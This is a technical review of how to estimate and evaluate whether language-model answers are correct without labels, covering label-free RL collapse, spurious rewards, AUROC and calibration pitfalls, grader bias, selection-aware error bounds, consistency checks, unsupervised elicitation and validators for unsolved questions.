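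*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows that a strong enough incentive for varied answers can prevent collapse. In one version of the model, a question has n possible answers, the reward is the probability that another sample agrees, and a term of strength c pulls the answers toward equal probability. If c is below 1/n, training almost always ends with one dominant answer, the one that was most likely at the start. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the answers end up equally likely. Between these boundaries, which are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers, the result depends on the starting probabilities. An answer that already has at least half of the probability keeps its lead unless c is above the higher boundary, so preventing a collapse can take a weaker incentive than reversing one.

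They also prove that an incentive that treats all answers alike preserves their order. Such an incentive can therefore keep 36 among the samples, but can't move it ahead of 42. When they ran TTRL on MATH-500 with an added bonus for rare answers, more problems had at least one correct answer among 32 samples, but single samples were correct less often. These results qualify He and colleagues' view that collapse is inevitable, but support their point that the reward can't correct a wrong majority.

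Other researchers have changed the reward itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes each round, and adds a check by an outside tool. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between responses and reports larger gains than earlier methods, though its rewards still come entirely from the model's own probabilities.

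### Random rewards can raise scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them useless or misleading. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
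| Nothing; each trace had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that the random reward worked because of clipping in GRPO, which limits how far a round of updates can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the cap, but GRPO stops pushing it down once it falls to 0.72. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the cap at 0.012. Random rewards push up and down equally on average, so the limits leave a net push toward what the model already tends to write.

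Before training, this model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those without it. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of solutions contained code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved accuracy reliably, though some runs improved by chance.

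Llama and OLMo models generally did not benefit from random rewards, and the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause as unsettled. One alternative explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in its training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated calculations, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement. A third explanation is that stronger models gain because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers, and that the effect of clipping is too small to account for the gains.

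In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains that neither memorized problems nor the accuracy of the rewarded traces can fully explain. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one saved before it began training on more task-focused data and one saved shortly after. They trained both on identical traces with identical random rewards, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the traces came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

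Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The best run is not typical, and finding it requires labels, but it shows that training can bring out an ability the model already has even when there is no question to answer.

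### What a gain says about the reward

A higher score after label-free training is weak evidence that the reward measured correctness. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the majority reward raised the score by 27.1 points and a random reward raised it by 21.4, so most of the gain from the majority reward may have had little to do with whether the majority was right. They also tried TTRL on other model families and often found no gain, although Zuo and colleagues had reported a rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B.

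A low starting score can also make a reward look better than it is. Before training with Intuitor, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K, largely because it wrote repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt. Its score of 71.1% after training therefore partly reflects learning to respond in the expected format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a better prompt.

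Some evidence does favor the label-free rewards. When Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards in the same setup, training collapsed, so Intuitor's gains probably didn't come just from running GRPO. True labels had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. On that benchmark, the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

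## How should estimators of correctness be tested?

Developers can compute self-consistency and token probabilities without labels, but they need labels to test how well either predicts correctness. The two-worlds theorem rules out measuring calibration from a model's outputs alone, and a training reward can keep rising while accuracy collapses. Even with labels, the same signal on the same answers can look excellent or useless, depending on the metric, the grader and how many settings the researchers tried before reporting one.

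### A good ranking need not improve a decision

Suppose two signals each rank eight answers, four right (R) and four wrong (W), from most to least trusted.

| | Ranking | AUROC | Accuracy of the top three | Accuracy of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | R R R W W W W R | 0.75 | 100% | 60% |
| Second signal | W R R R R W W W | 0.75 | 67% | 80% |

A developer who will accept only three answers should use the first signal, and one who will accept five should use the second. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect answers, while the accuracy of the accepted answers depends only on which answers score above the cut-off.

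*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports both kinds of result for models that choose a software function and fill in its inputs. On one group of tasks, withholding the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. Out of every 100 calls, about 11 wrong ones and 19 right ones were withheld. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong call does compared with a missing one. The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure. One method overtook another at a 30% rejection rate, which could not be predicted from their AUROCs.

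A weighted vote can also choose the wrong answer when the scores rank the responses well. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five responses, where four give the same wrong answer with a certainty score of 1 each and the fifth is right with a score of 2. The ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. This is one way an informative signal can make no difference, as in Althoubi's 280 comparisons of weighted and plain voting. Althoubi also cites an experiment by Ding that used confidence to send each question to one of three sizes of model. This method had an accuracy of 0.36, compared with 0.40 for always using the middle size.

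Another example from Zhou and colleagues shows how pooling questions inflates AUROC. A model gives ten responses to each of two questions. Nine are right on the first question and one is right on the second. If every response to the first question scores 1 and every response to the second scores 0, the pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues measured this difference in five reasoning models, using four certainty scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond. In all 20 combinations, certainty was better at ranking questions by the model's accuracy than at ranking right and wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, ranking answers to the same question was near chance. Information about difficulty appeared early in a trace, while the weaker information about the answer was concentrated near the end. They therefore used early certainty to decide how many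 responses to draw and late certainty to weight the votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy and used 82% fewer tokens than a vote over 256 responses, which reached 78.7%. The reduction in tokens came from the early scores, and the benefit of weighting varied by model.

### A low calibration error can be just as misleading

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of confidence as vote weights, using nine models and four datasets. For each kind, the table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) after rescaling, how often a correct response had higher confidence than an incorrect one to the same question, and how many fewer samples a ten-sample weighted vote needed than an equally accurate plain vote.

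| Kind of confidence | ECE | Pairs in the right order | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated kind of confidence helped the vote least. Ranking the four methods by how well they ordered answers within a question gave the same order as ranking them by savings, although this would happen by chance one time in 24. The size of the benefit also depends on the outcome measured. P(True) gave a 46% saving, but with ten samples for both methods, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms. Taubenfeld and colleagues also needed labeled questions to tune how strongly confidence affected the weights.

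Calibration error misses how much a signal's reports vary with the truth. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), includes both:

Brier score = calibration error (squared) − resolution + a(1 − a).

Here a is overall accuracy, and resolution measures how far the accuracy of each confidence group is from a. If 60% of answers are right, a signal that is always 0.6 has no calibration error, no resolution and a Brier score of 0.24. A signal that is 0.9 for half of the answers and 0.3 for the rest, matching the accuracy of each half, also has no calibration error, but its resolution is 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.15.

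*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that real confidence signals can have similar calibration error but different resolution. Three signals had expected calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to distinguish statistically, but the signal based on behavioral consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

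### Lucky guesses limit AUROC

In Althoubi's experiments, agreement between Gemma-3-12B's samples had an AUROC of only 0.605 on GPQA Diamond. Guessing can lower the AUROC even when the signal works. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets a quarter of them right, and no signal from the model's output can separate the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

To find the highest possible AUROC, Althoubi assumes that a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, and so

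K = (a − c)/(1 − c).

A share K/a of the right answers then comes from knowledge. An ideal signal ranks all of these above every wrong answer. The other right answers, a share (1 − K)c/a, are lucky guesses, which outrank a wrong answer only half of the time. The ceiling is therefore

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a.

Gemma's accuracy was 0.386 and c is 0.25, so K is 0.136/0.75, or about 0.181. Known answers make up 47% of its right answers and lucky guesses 53%, which gives a ceiling of 0.470 + 0.265, or 0.735. Agreement's observed AUROC of 0.605 covers about 45% of the distance from chance to that ceiling. For Qwen3-32B with long reasoning on, the AUROC was 0.773 and the ceiling 0.927, so agreement covered about 64% of the distance. Guessing therefore explains only part of the difference between the two models.

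The ceiling also depends on the number of options. With ten options instead of four, a model with Gemma's accuracy would have a ceiling of 0.912. Comparing raw AUROCs between a four-option test and an open-ended one can therefore make a signal seem to fail on one subject when the difference comes only from the format.

Althoubi argues that partial knowledge can only lower the true ceiling. That is right for a model that narrows the options to two and then guesses, but not for one that chooses a tempting wrong option. If a model knew 38.6% of the answers and chose such an option on all the remaining questions, it would make no lucky guesses, and a signal that detected those choices could have an AUROC of 1. The formula is therefore better used as a reference point than as a strict limit. All 16 AUROCs that Althoubi checked were at least 0.094 below their ceilings, which is consistent with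 the assumption but is only a weak test of it.

### A grader can share a signal's bias

A program can easily check a number or an option letter. For answers written as sentences, many researchers have used ROUGE-L, which counts the words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of the answer's six words matches. The usual version of ROUGE-L combines these proportions, 1 and 1/6, into a score of about 0.29. Several studies counted an answer as correct only if it scored at least 0.5, so they would have marked this one wrong.

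Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how grading errors affect AUROC. Let u be the share of answers marked right that are right, v the share marked wrong that are wrong, and A the true AUROC. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the signal, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (u + v − 1)(A − 0.5).

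When u and v are both 0.9, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and a signal with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Every signal's measured AUROC is lower than its true value, but the better signal still ranks first.

Grading mistakes that are related to the signal being tested can change how estimators rank. Suppose there are 40 short and 40 long answers, and half of each are right. Length then doesn't predict correctness, and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects ten of the 20 right long answers, the answers marked right are 20 short and ten long, and those marked wrong are 20 short and 30 long. A signal that scores short answers higher then has a measured AUROC of 0.63. Sequence probability also tends to be higher for short answers, so its measured AUROC would be inflated too.

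Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven graders, four models and four question-answering datasets. Answer length alone was competitive under graders that compared words or their numerical representations, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers. When people checked 450 of the answers, the language-model judges agreed with them more than the other graders did. The tests used one-sentence answers from older models with about seven billion parameters, so the ranking of graders may not carry over to other tasks. A language-model judge can also share a different bias with the uncertainty measure, such as a preference for a certain writing style. This risk is especially high when the same model judges the answers and supplies the confidence.

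Most studies of reasoning avoid ROUGE-L by matching the final answer exactly, but length can still affect the labels. Althoubi's grader marked a response wrong when it couldn't find one of the offered options in it, and these responses tended to be long. A token limit has a similar effect, because a trace that reaches it is long and unfinished. In either case, length scores better as an estimator because it predicts which responses lack a readable answer.

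### The best of many settings looks better than it is

A system that votes over samples has a prompt, a temperature, a number of samples and perhaps a stopping rule. Developers usually try many combinations of these settings on the same labeled questions and keep the one that scores best. That score is partly due to luck, so an error bar calculated as if only one combination had been tried is too narrow.

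Li and Long measured the effect with 25 such combinations, which they call recipes, using recorded answers from GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K. They drew 150 labeled problems at random, chose the recipe with the fewest errors, and calculated a standard 95% upper bound on its error rate. The error rate on the remaining problems exceeded the bound in 22.5% of 3,000 draws. For recipes fixed in advance, the bound's average failure rate ranged from 4.2% to 6.8% across four sets of experiments. Choosing among four or five recipes raised it to between 8% and 9%.

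If all 25 recipes were equally good and their bounds failed independently 5% of the time, at least one bound would fail in 72% of draws. The recipe with the fewest errors would have the lowest bound, so its bound would fail whenever any bound did. The observed failure rate was lower, probably because the recipes were tested on the same problems and shared many of the same traces.

One remedy is to choose a recipe on half of the labeled questions and calculate its error bar on the other half. Li and Long's certificate uses every label for both purposes. Before seeing any labeled results, the developer divides a total weight of 1 among the recipes. The method then gives each recipe an upper bound on its error rate, and with 95% probability all of these bounds hold throughout labeling. The developer can therefore compare recipes and stop labeling early without invalidating the chosen recipe's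 bound.

For a recipe with weight P and an observed error rate x on n questions, the bound is the largest q that satisfies

x log(x/q) + (1 − x) log[(1 − x)/(1 − q)] ≤ [log(1/P) + log(2√n · n(n + 1)/0.05)] / n.

The left side measures how surprising x would be if the true error rate were q. A smaller weight P allows a larger q, so each additional candidate loosens the bounds. In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, the four recipes had equal weight, and the chosen one was wrong on 3.9% of the 659 labeled problems. The numerator on the right is then 21.3, which gives the bound of 10.9%, almost three times the 3.9% error rate on the held-out problems.

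The choice of recipe accounts for little of that gap. Choosing among four adds 1.4 to the numerator of 21.3, and choosing among 25 would add 3.2. About 17 comes from allowing the developer to stop at any time and from approximations in the proof. Li and Long report that another method, which also permits selection and early stopping but works only for a countable list of recipes, gave a bound of 6.7% on the same data. That method is the better choice for a short list. Li and Long's own certificate never failed in 12,000 trials across the four sets of experiments, which also suggests that it is conservative.

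Labeling is the most laborious part of testing, and accurate systems require the most labels. This table gives the number of labeled questions needed to certify an error rate no more than twice the true one.

| True error rate | Labels needed, 4 recipes | Labels needed, 24 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,917 | 9,546 |
| 2% | 4,076 | 4,388 |
| 5% | 1,387 | 1,507 |
| 10% | 571 | 626 |
| 20% | 201 | 223 |

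Showing that one recipe beats another can take far fewer labels if both answer the same questions, because only the questions where their results differ affect the comparison. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, Li and Long needed 935 problems to show that voting over nine samples beat taking one. They would have needed about 21,000 if they had waited for the two recipes' separate certificates to stop overlapping.

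### Calibration on another family of models

A bound or calibration measured on one model may not hold for another. Althoubi fitted the six-signal formula to answers from each of three model families and tested it on the other two. The formula usually ranked answers almost as well on a new family as on its own, with AUROCs of 0.806 to 0.864 in five of the six transfers, compared with 0.819 to 0.870 within a family. The transfer from Gemma-3 to Qwen3 was the exception, at 0.728.

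The stated probabilities transferred much less well. When Althoubi applied the Gemma-3 formula to Olmo-3, the probabilities were off by about a third of the scale on average (an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a formula fitted to Olmo-3). A threshold such as "accept answers above 0.9" would therefore mean something quite different for Olmo-3, even though the formula still ranked its answers fairly well.

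Some signals rank right answers above wrong ones on one benchmark and do the reverse on another. For a single model, the AUROC of entropy over the answer's tokens ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 depending on the benchmark, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to rank above right ones. A developer who tested the signal only on the best of these benchmarks would not have seen this reversal.

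### The smallest calibration difference a benchmark can show

Wang estimates how precisely a benchmark can measure calibration. The precision of an ECE depends on B, the number of confidence groups. Wide groups blur changes in the calibration gap, which causes an error of up to about L/B, where L is again the limit on how fast the gap can change. Narrow groups contain few answers, which adds noise of about √(εB/n) for a model with error rate ε on n questions. The best choice of B balances the two, leaving an uncertainty of about

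(Lε/n)^(1/3).

Wang treats this as the smallest calibration difference that a benchmark can detect. With L = 1, it is 0.136 for a model with a 50% error rate on GPQA Diamond (198 questions), 0.039 for an 8% error rate on the GSM8K test set (1,319 questions), and 0.022 for a 15% error rate on MMLU (14,042 questions). Detecting a difference half as large takes eight times as many questions. For a 30-problem AIME contest, the formula gives 0.19 at a 20% error rate and 0.30 at 80%. Ma and colleagues measured a 0.05 increase in overconfidence on AIME 2024, which is much smaller than either value. The difference between 0.343 and 0.097 in Althoubi's transfer test is larger than the estimate for GPQA Diamond.

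These are rough guides, because Wang proves how the uncertainty changes with L, ε and n but leaves the constants open, then sets them to 1 for the published figures. The proof is also for the worst case, so a real model's calibration may be easier to measure. Wang concludes that the improvements typically claimed on seven of 11 benchmarks are too small to verify. That seems too harsh for claims about accuracy, which takes far fewer questions to measure. On MMLU, Wang's own estimates of the uncertainty are about 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy.

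Choosing which answers to label can help. Wang's estimate falls to about √(ε/n), or 0.05 for GPQA Diamond, if the researcher concentrates labels on answers at certain confidence levels. In a test with 2,000 MMLU labels, this approach estimated the calibration error of three models to within 0.01 on average.

### Gains often disappear on other tasks and better models

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (Jerge and Evans, 2025) reviews tests of methods meant to make an existing model more reliable. The studies used such different benchmarks and models that their results were hard to compare, so Jerge and Evans ran several methods under common conditions. Methods that helped weaker models a lot often did nothing for stronger ones.

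The summary *TMLR: Inference-time Methods for LLM Reliability* lists six methods: self-consistency, step-by-step prompting, two ways of searching through possible lines of thought, a method that alternates reasoning with actions, and debate between models. Each lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark. GSM8K and a document-merging task were the only benchmarks on which all six helped on average, so a researcher who tested a method only on GSM8K could easily have concluded that it worked in general.

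Vaugrante et al. (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, found few statistically significant differences between prompting techniques on reasoning questions whose labels they had checked by hand, though small tests can also miss real differences. Most of the techniques in these two studies try to produce better answers rather than estimate correctness, so the studies are indirect evidence about estimators. But DeepConf's filtering has shown a similar pattern. Its largest gain was for one model, and later tests on other data found little or no benefit.

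### What a paper should report

Althoubi recommends writing predictions down before running the analysis. Five of that study's own sixteen failed. Beyond that, a reader needs a few things to judge an estimator:

- The result of the decision it is meant to improve, such as accuracy after choosing, abstaining or stopping, along with the share of questions answered, the tokens used and the result of a plain vote at the same cost.
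- AUROC within questions as well as across them, next to the AUROC of trace length alone and, for multiple-choice tests, the guessing ceiling.
- How the grader works, how often it found no readable answer, the token limit, and a comparison with human verdicts if a language model did the grading.
- Every setting the researchers tried, which labels they used to choose among them, and an error bar that allows for the choice.
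- Calibration on a dataset and a model family that played no part in the fitting, with enough labeled questions to detect the difference claimed.

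## What can be done when nobody knows the answer?

All the tests in the previous section need labels for the kind of question people will use the estimator on. Nobody has those labels for open research problems or forecasts about 2028. Developers can test an estimator on easier questions and hope the result carries over, or they can look for evidence that doesn't require labels.

### From easy questions to hard ones

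An estimator can become much less trustworthy on hard questions even if it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Suppose a validator accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 70% of the answers to easy questions are right, 90% of the accepted answers are right (0.56 out of 0.62). If only 5% of the answers to hard questions are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 17% (0.04 out of 0.23). Correcting for this requires knowing roughly what share of the answers to the hard questions are right.

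*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers accepted fewer right answers as problems got harder, while difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. One reason is that a verifier often works out its own answer for comparison, and if that answer is wrong, it may reject a right one. The verifier's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on a set of hard problems.

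Confidence signals can also reverse on a new dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and applied them to HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. The probes' AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The datasets differ in more than difficulty, but the second result shows that the model's hidden states contained the information needed to detect hallucinations.

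*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with stated confidence. After reinforcement learning meant to improve calibration, average confidence still exceeded accuracy by 23 points on a hard mathematics benchmark and by 52 points on a set of factual questions unlike the training data. Adding a training stage before the reinforcement learning roughly halved the calibration error on the mathematics benchmark and left it at 31% on the factual questions.

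Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, studied the related problem of training models to answer questions. They used the results of thousands of models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, divided each benchmark into ten levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The gains shrank with distance from the training level, and at distant levels some models did worse than before training. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little correlation with difficulty for the models. So a developer who validates an estimator on questions people find easy may not be testing it on questions that are easy for the model.

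*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Training on simpler planning problems improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the only method Kordi and colleagues used. The training method may explain some of the disagreement. But the harder planning problems needed more steps of the same procedure, and an open research problem may need a new procedure.

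In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report the experiments that come closest to estimating correctness. They trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it for harder judgments. It separated safe from malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 for the 8B version. They also combined solutions to GSM8K math problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. The probe and all the label-free methods they tested were about as confident about the opinions as about the math. Some open questions may also have no definite answer, and these methods would do little to identify them.

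A cautious threshold can prevent errors without being useful. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold calibrated on easy questions made the system abstain on every hard one. The paper notes that this was partly a result of the experiment's design, which defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold used. A threshold calibrated on hard questions was so strict that the system abstained on almost all the easy ones.

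### Contradictions prove an error

We can detect some mistakes without knowing any right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for inputs whose correct answers must satisfy a known relation, and checks whether the model's answers satisfy it. In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, so it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

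One study applied consistency checks to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. But when 200,000 such positions were rotated or mirrored, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela lowered the chance to 0%. An amateur can see that something is wrong with those two ratings without being able to find the best move.

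Random testing understates how many such failures exist. A search that gradually modified positions to increase the contradiction found up to nine times as many. Giving Leela eight times as much computation for each rating only reduced the number of failures by a factor of three to seven.

Passing consistency checks proves much less than failing them. For example, a model that gives every event a 50% chance never contradicts itself about an event and its negation.

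Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure how serious a contradiction is by treating forecasts as prices. Suppose a model gives probability f to an event and g to its negation. A trader moves these prices to a consistent pair, p and 1 − p, and for each question earns the logarithm of the new probability of what happens minus the logarithm of the old one. The total profit is 2 log p − log[f(1 − g)] if the event happens and 2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − f)g] if it doesn't. Choosing p to make the two equal guarantees a profit of

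V = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

This is 0 when f and g add up to 1. For f = 0.5 and g = 0.6, it is about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation pairs built from prediction-market questions.

The study tested whether consistency indicates accuracy, using questions about events in mid-2024 whose outcomes were already known. The table shows the correlation across forecasting models between the size of a model's contradictions and its Brier score. A positive value means that less consistent models also tended to be less accurate.

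| Check | What must hold | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

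Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains some of the correlation between the two. The error rate on MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not much lower than those of the ten checks combined. The conditional check had a considerably higher correlation, though it was the best of ten checks on a small set of models. Even a perfect correlation would only help a user choose between forecasters, not decide which of a forecaster's predictions to believe.

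Making a model consistent also did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, which improved consistency on the checks they used for the adjustment but not reliably on others. A simple calculation suggests why accuracy barely benefits. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, changing these to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the sum of their squared errors by only 0.005, whether or not the event happens. The forecast for the event itself still gets worse if the event happens.

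Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can run the checks now and, once the questions resolve, see whether the more consistent models were more accurate over several years.

### Labels that predict one another

Many sets of labels are free of contradictions, so logic alone can't choose among them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add the requirement that a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Let xᵢ be a question with a proposed answer and yᵢ its label, "true" or "false". The score of a whole set of labels D is

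U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I(D),

where I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both being "true", and α sets the relative weight. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the method searches step by step.

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the others.
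3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and prefers the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls, it may still keep the change, but with a probability that shrinks over the search.

The search can revisit examples it has already labeled and correct early mistakes. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. Its accuracy was 77.0% at judging GSM8K solutions, compared with 78.1% after training on the true labels, and 90.9% at judging TruthfulQA answers, compared with 92.0%. At identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, its accuracy was 79.7%. People scored about 60% on that task, so the method can find labels that are more accurate than human ones.

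The method works only when the model already has the relevant concept and that concept is the natural one to apply. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. The method can also fail because its score rewards predictable labels, and labels are very easy to predict if they are all the same. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions on a task that compared two responses to a user's request, the search almost always ended with identical labels.

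A coherent set of labels can also reflect the wrong concept. Canavan and colleagues tested several related methods, including a less compute-intensive iterative one that *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* had compared with the original search. When the prompt for a GSM8K problem mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. In a test on political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because a user without correct labels to check against can see only that the method's labels fit together.

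*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee that this kind of method works, provided the original model is a good approximation of the process that generated the data. As with agreeing witnesses, this is an assumption about the source. It is plausible for school mathematics, which is common in the model's training data, but could easily be false for a research problem where the same mistaken belief appears throughout the published literature.

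### Screening answers to unsolved questions

Another approach uses models only to narrow the candidates and leaves the verdict to experts. For the benchmark *UQ* (2025), Nie, Liu and colleagues started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange. Rules based on age, views and votes reduced these to 33,916, language models reduced them to 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500. These questions include mathematical proofs, questions about old computers, and requests to identify a half-remembered novel.

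Checking an answer may be easier than finding it, which is one reason to expect screening to work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. That is a low standard, because a model that approved every step would judge the same share correctly as it had written correctly.

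The main validator in *UQ* has three stages. A model first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real question, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It performs each check three times, and the answer must pass every time.

Nie and colleagues tuned their validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the correct answers are known. About 13% of the 500 were right. The most precise validator, which required two models to agree, accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected the other 49 right answers. Its accuracy was 85.4%, but rejecting everything would have scored 87%. The validator was still useful because 40% of the answers it accepted were right, about three times the share among all answers.

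A validator based on OpenAI's o3, which had a precision of 31% on the labeled set, screened answers to the unsolved questions. The best answering model passed it on 15% of the questions. Experts or the original askers then checked 91 of the 144 questions on which some answer had passed, and found correct answers to 10. That is a precision of 11%, about a third of the labeled figure. A smaller share of correct answers could explain the drop. If the validator still accepted 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones, its precision would be 11% when about 4% of all answers were correct.

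By the same arithmetic, the validator would look better if the answers came from stronger models than the 2025 ones tested. But many wrong answers cited references that don't exist, and the validator accepted them without looking up the references. Simpler validators also overrated answers from their own model family, and the ranking of the answering models changed unpredictably from one validator to another. Nie and colleagues therefore credit a model with solving a question only after people have verified the answer.

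### Proofs that a program can check

For some mathematical questions, a program can check the answer instead of an expert. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write theorems and proofs, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. The result doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on how many samples agree, so it is ground truth even for a problem nobody has solved before.

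*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for Lean proofs. The best system resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. These success rates, 2.5% and 9%, are of the same order as the 4% estimated for the unsolved questions in *UQ*. With Lean, however, the many failed attempts cost only money, because the compiler rejected them without an expert having to read them.

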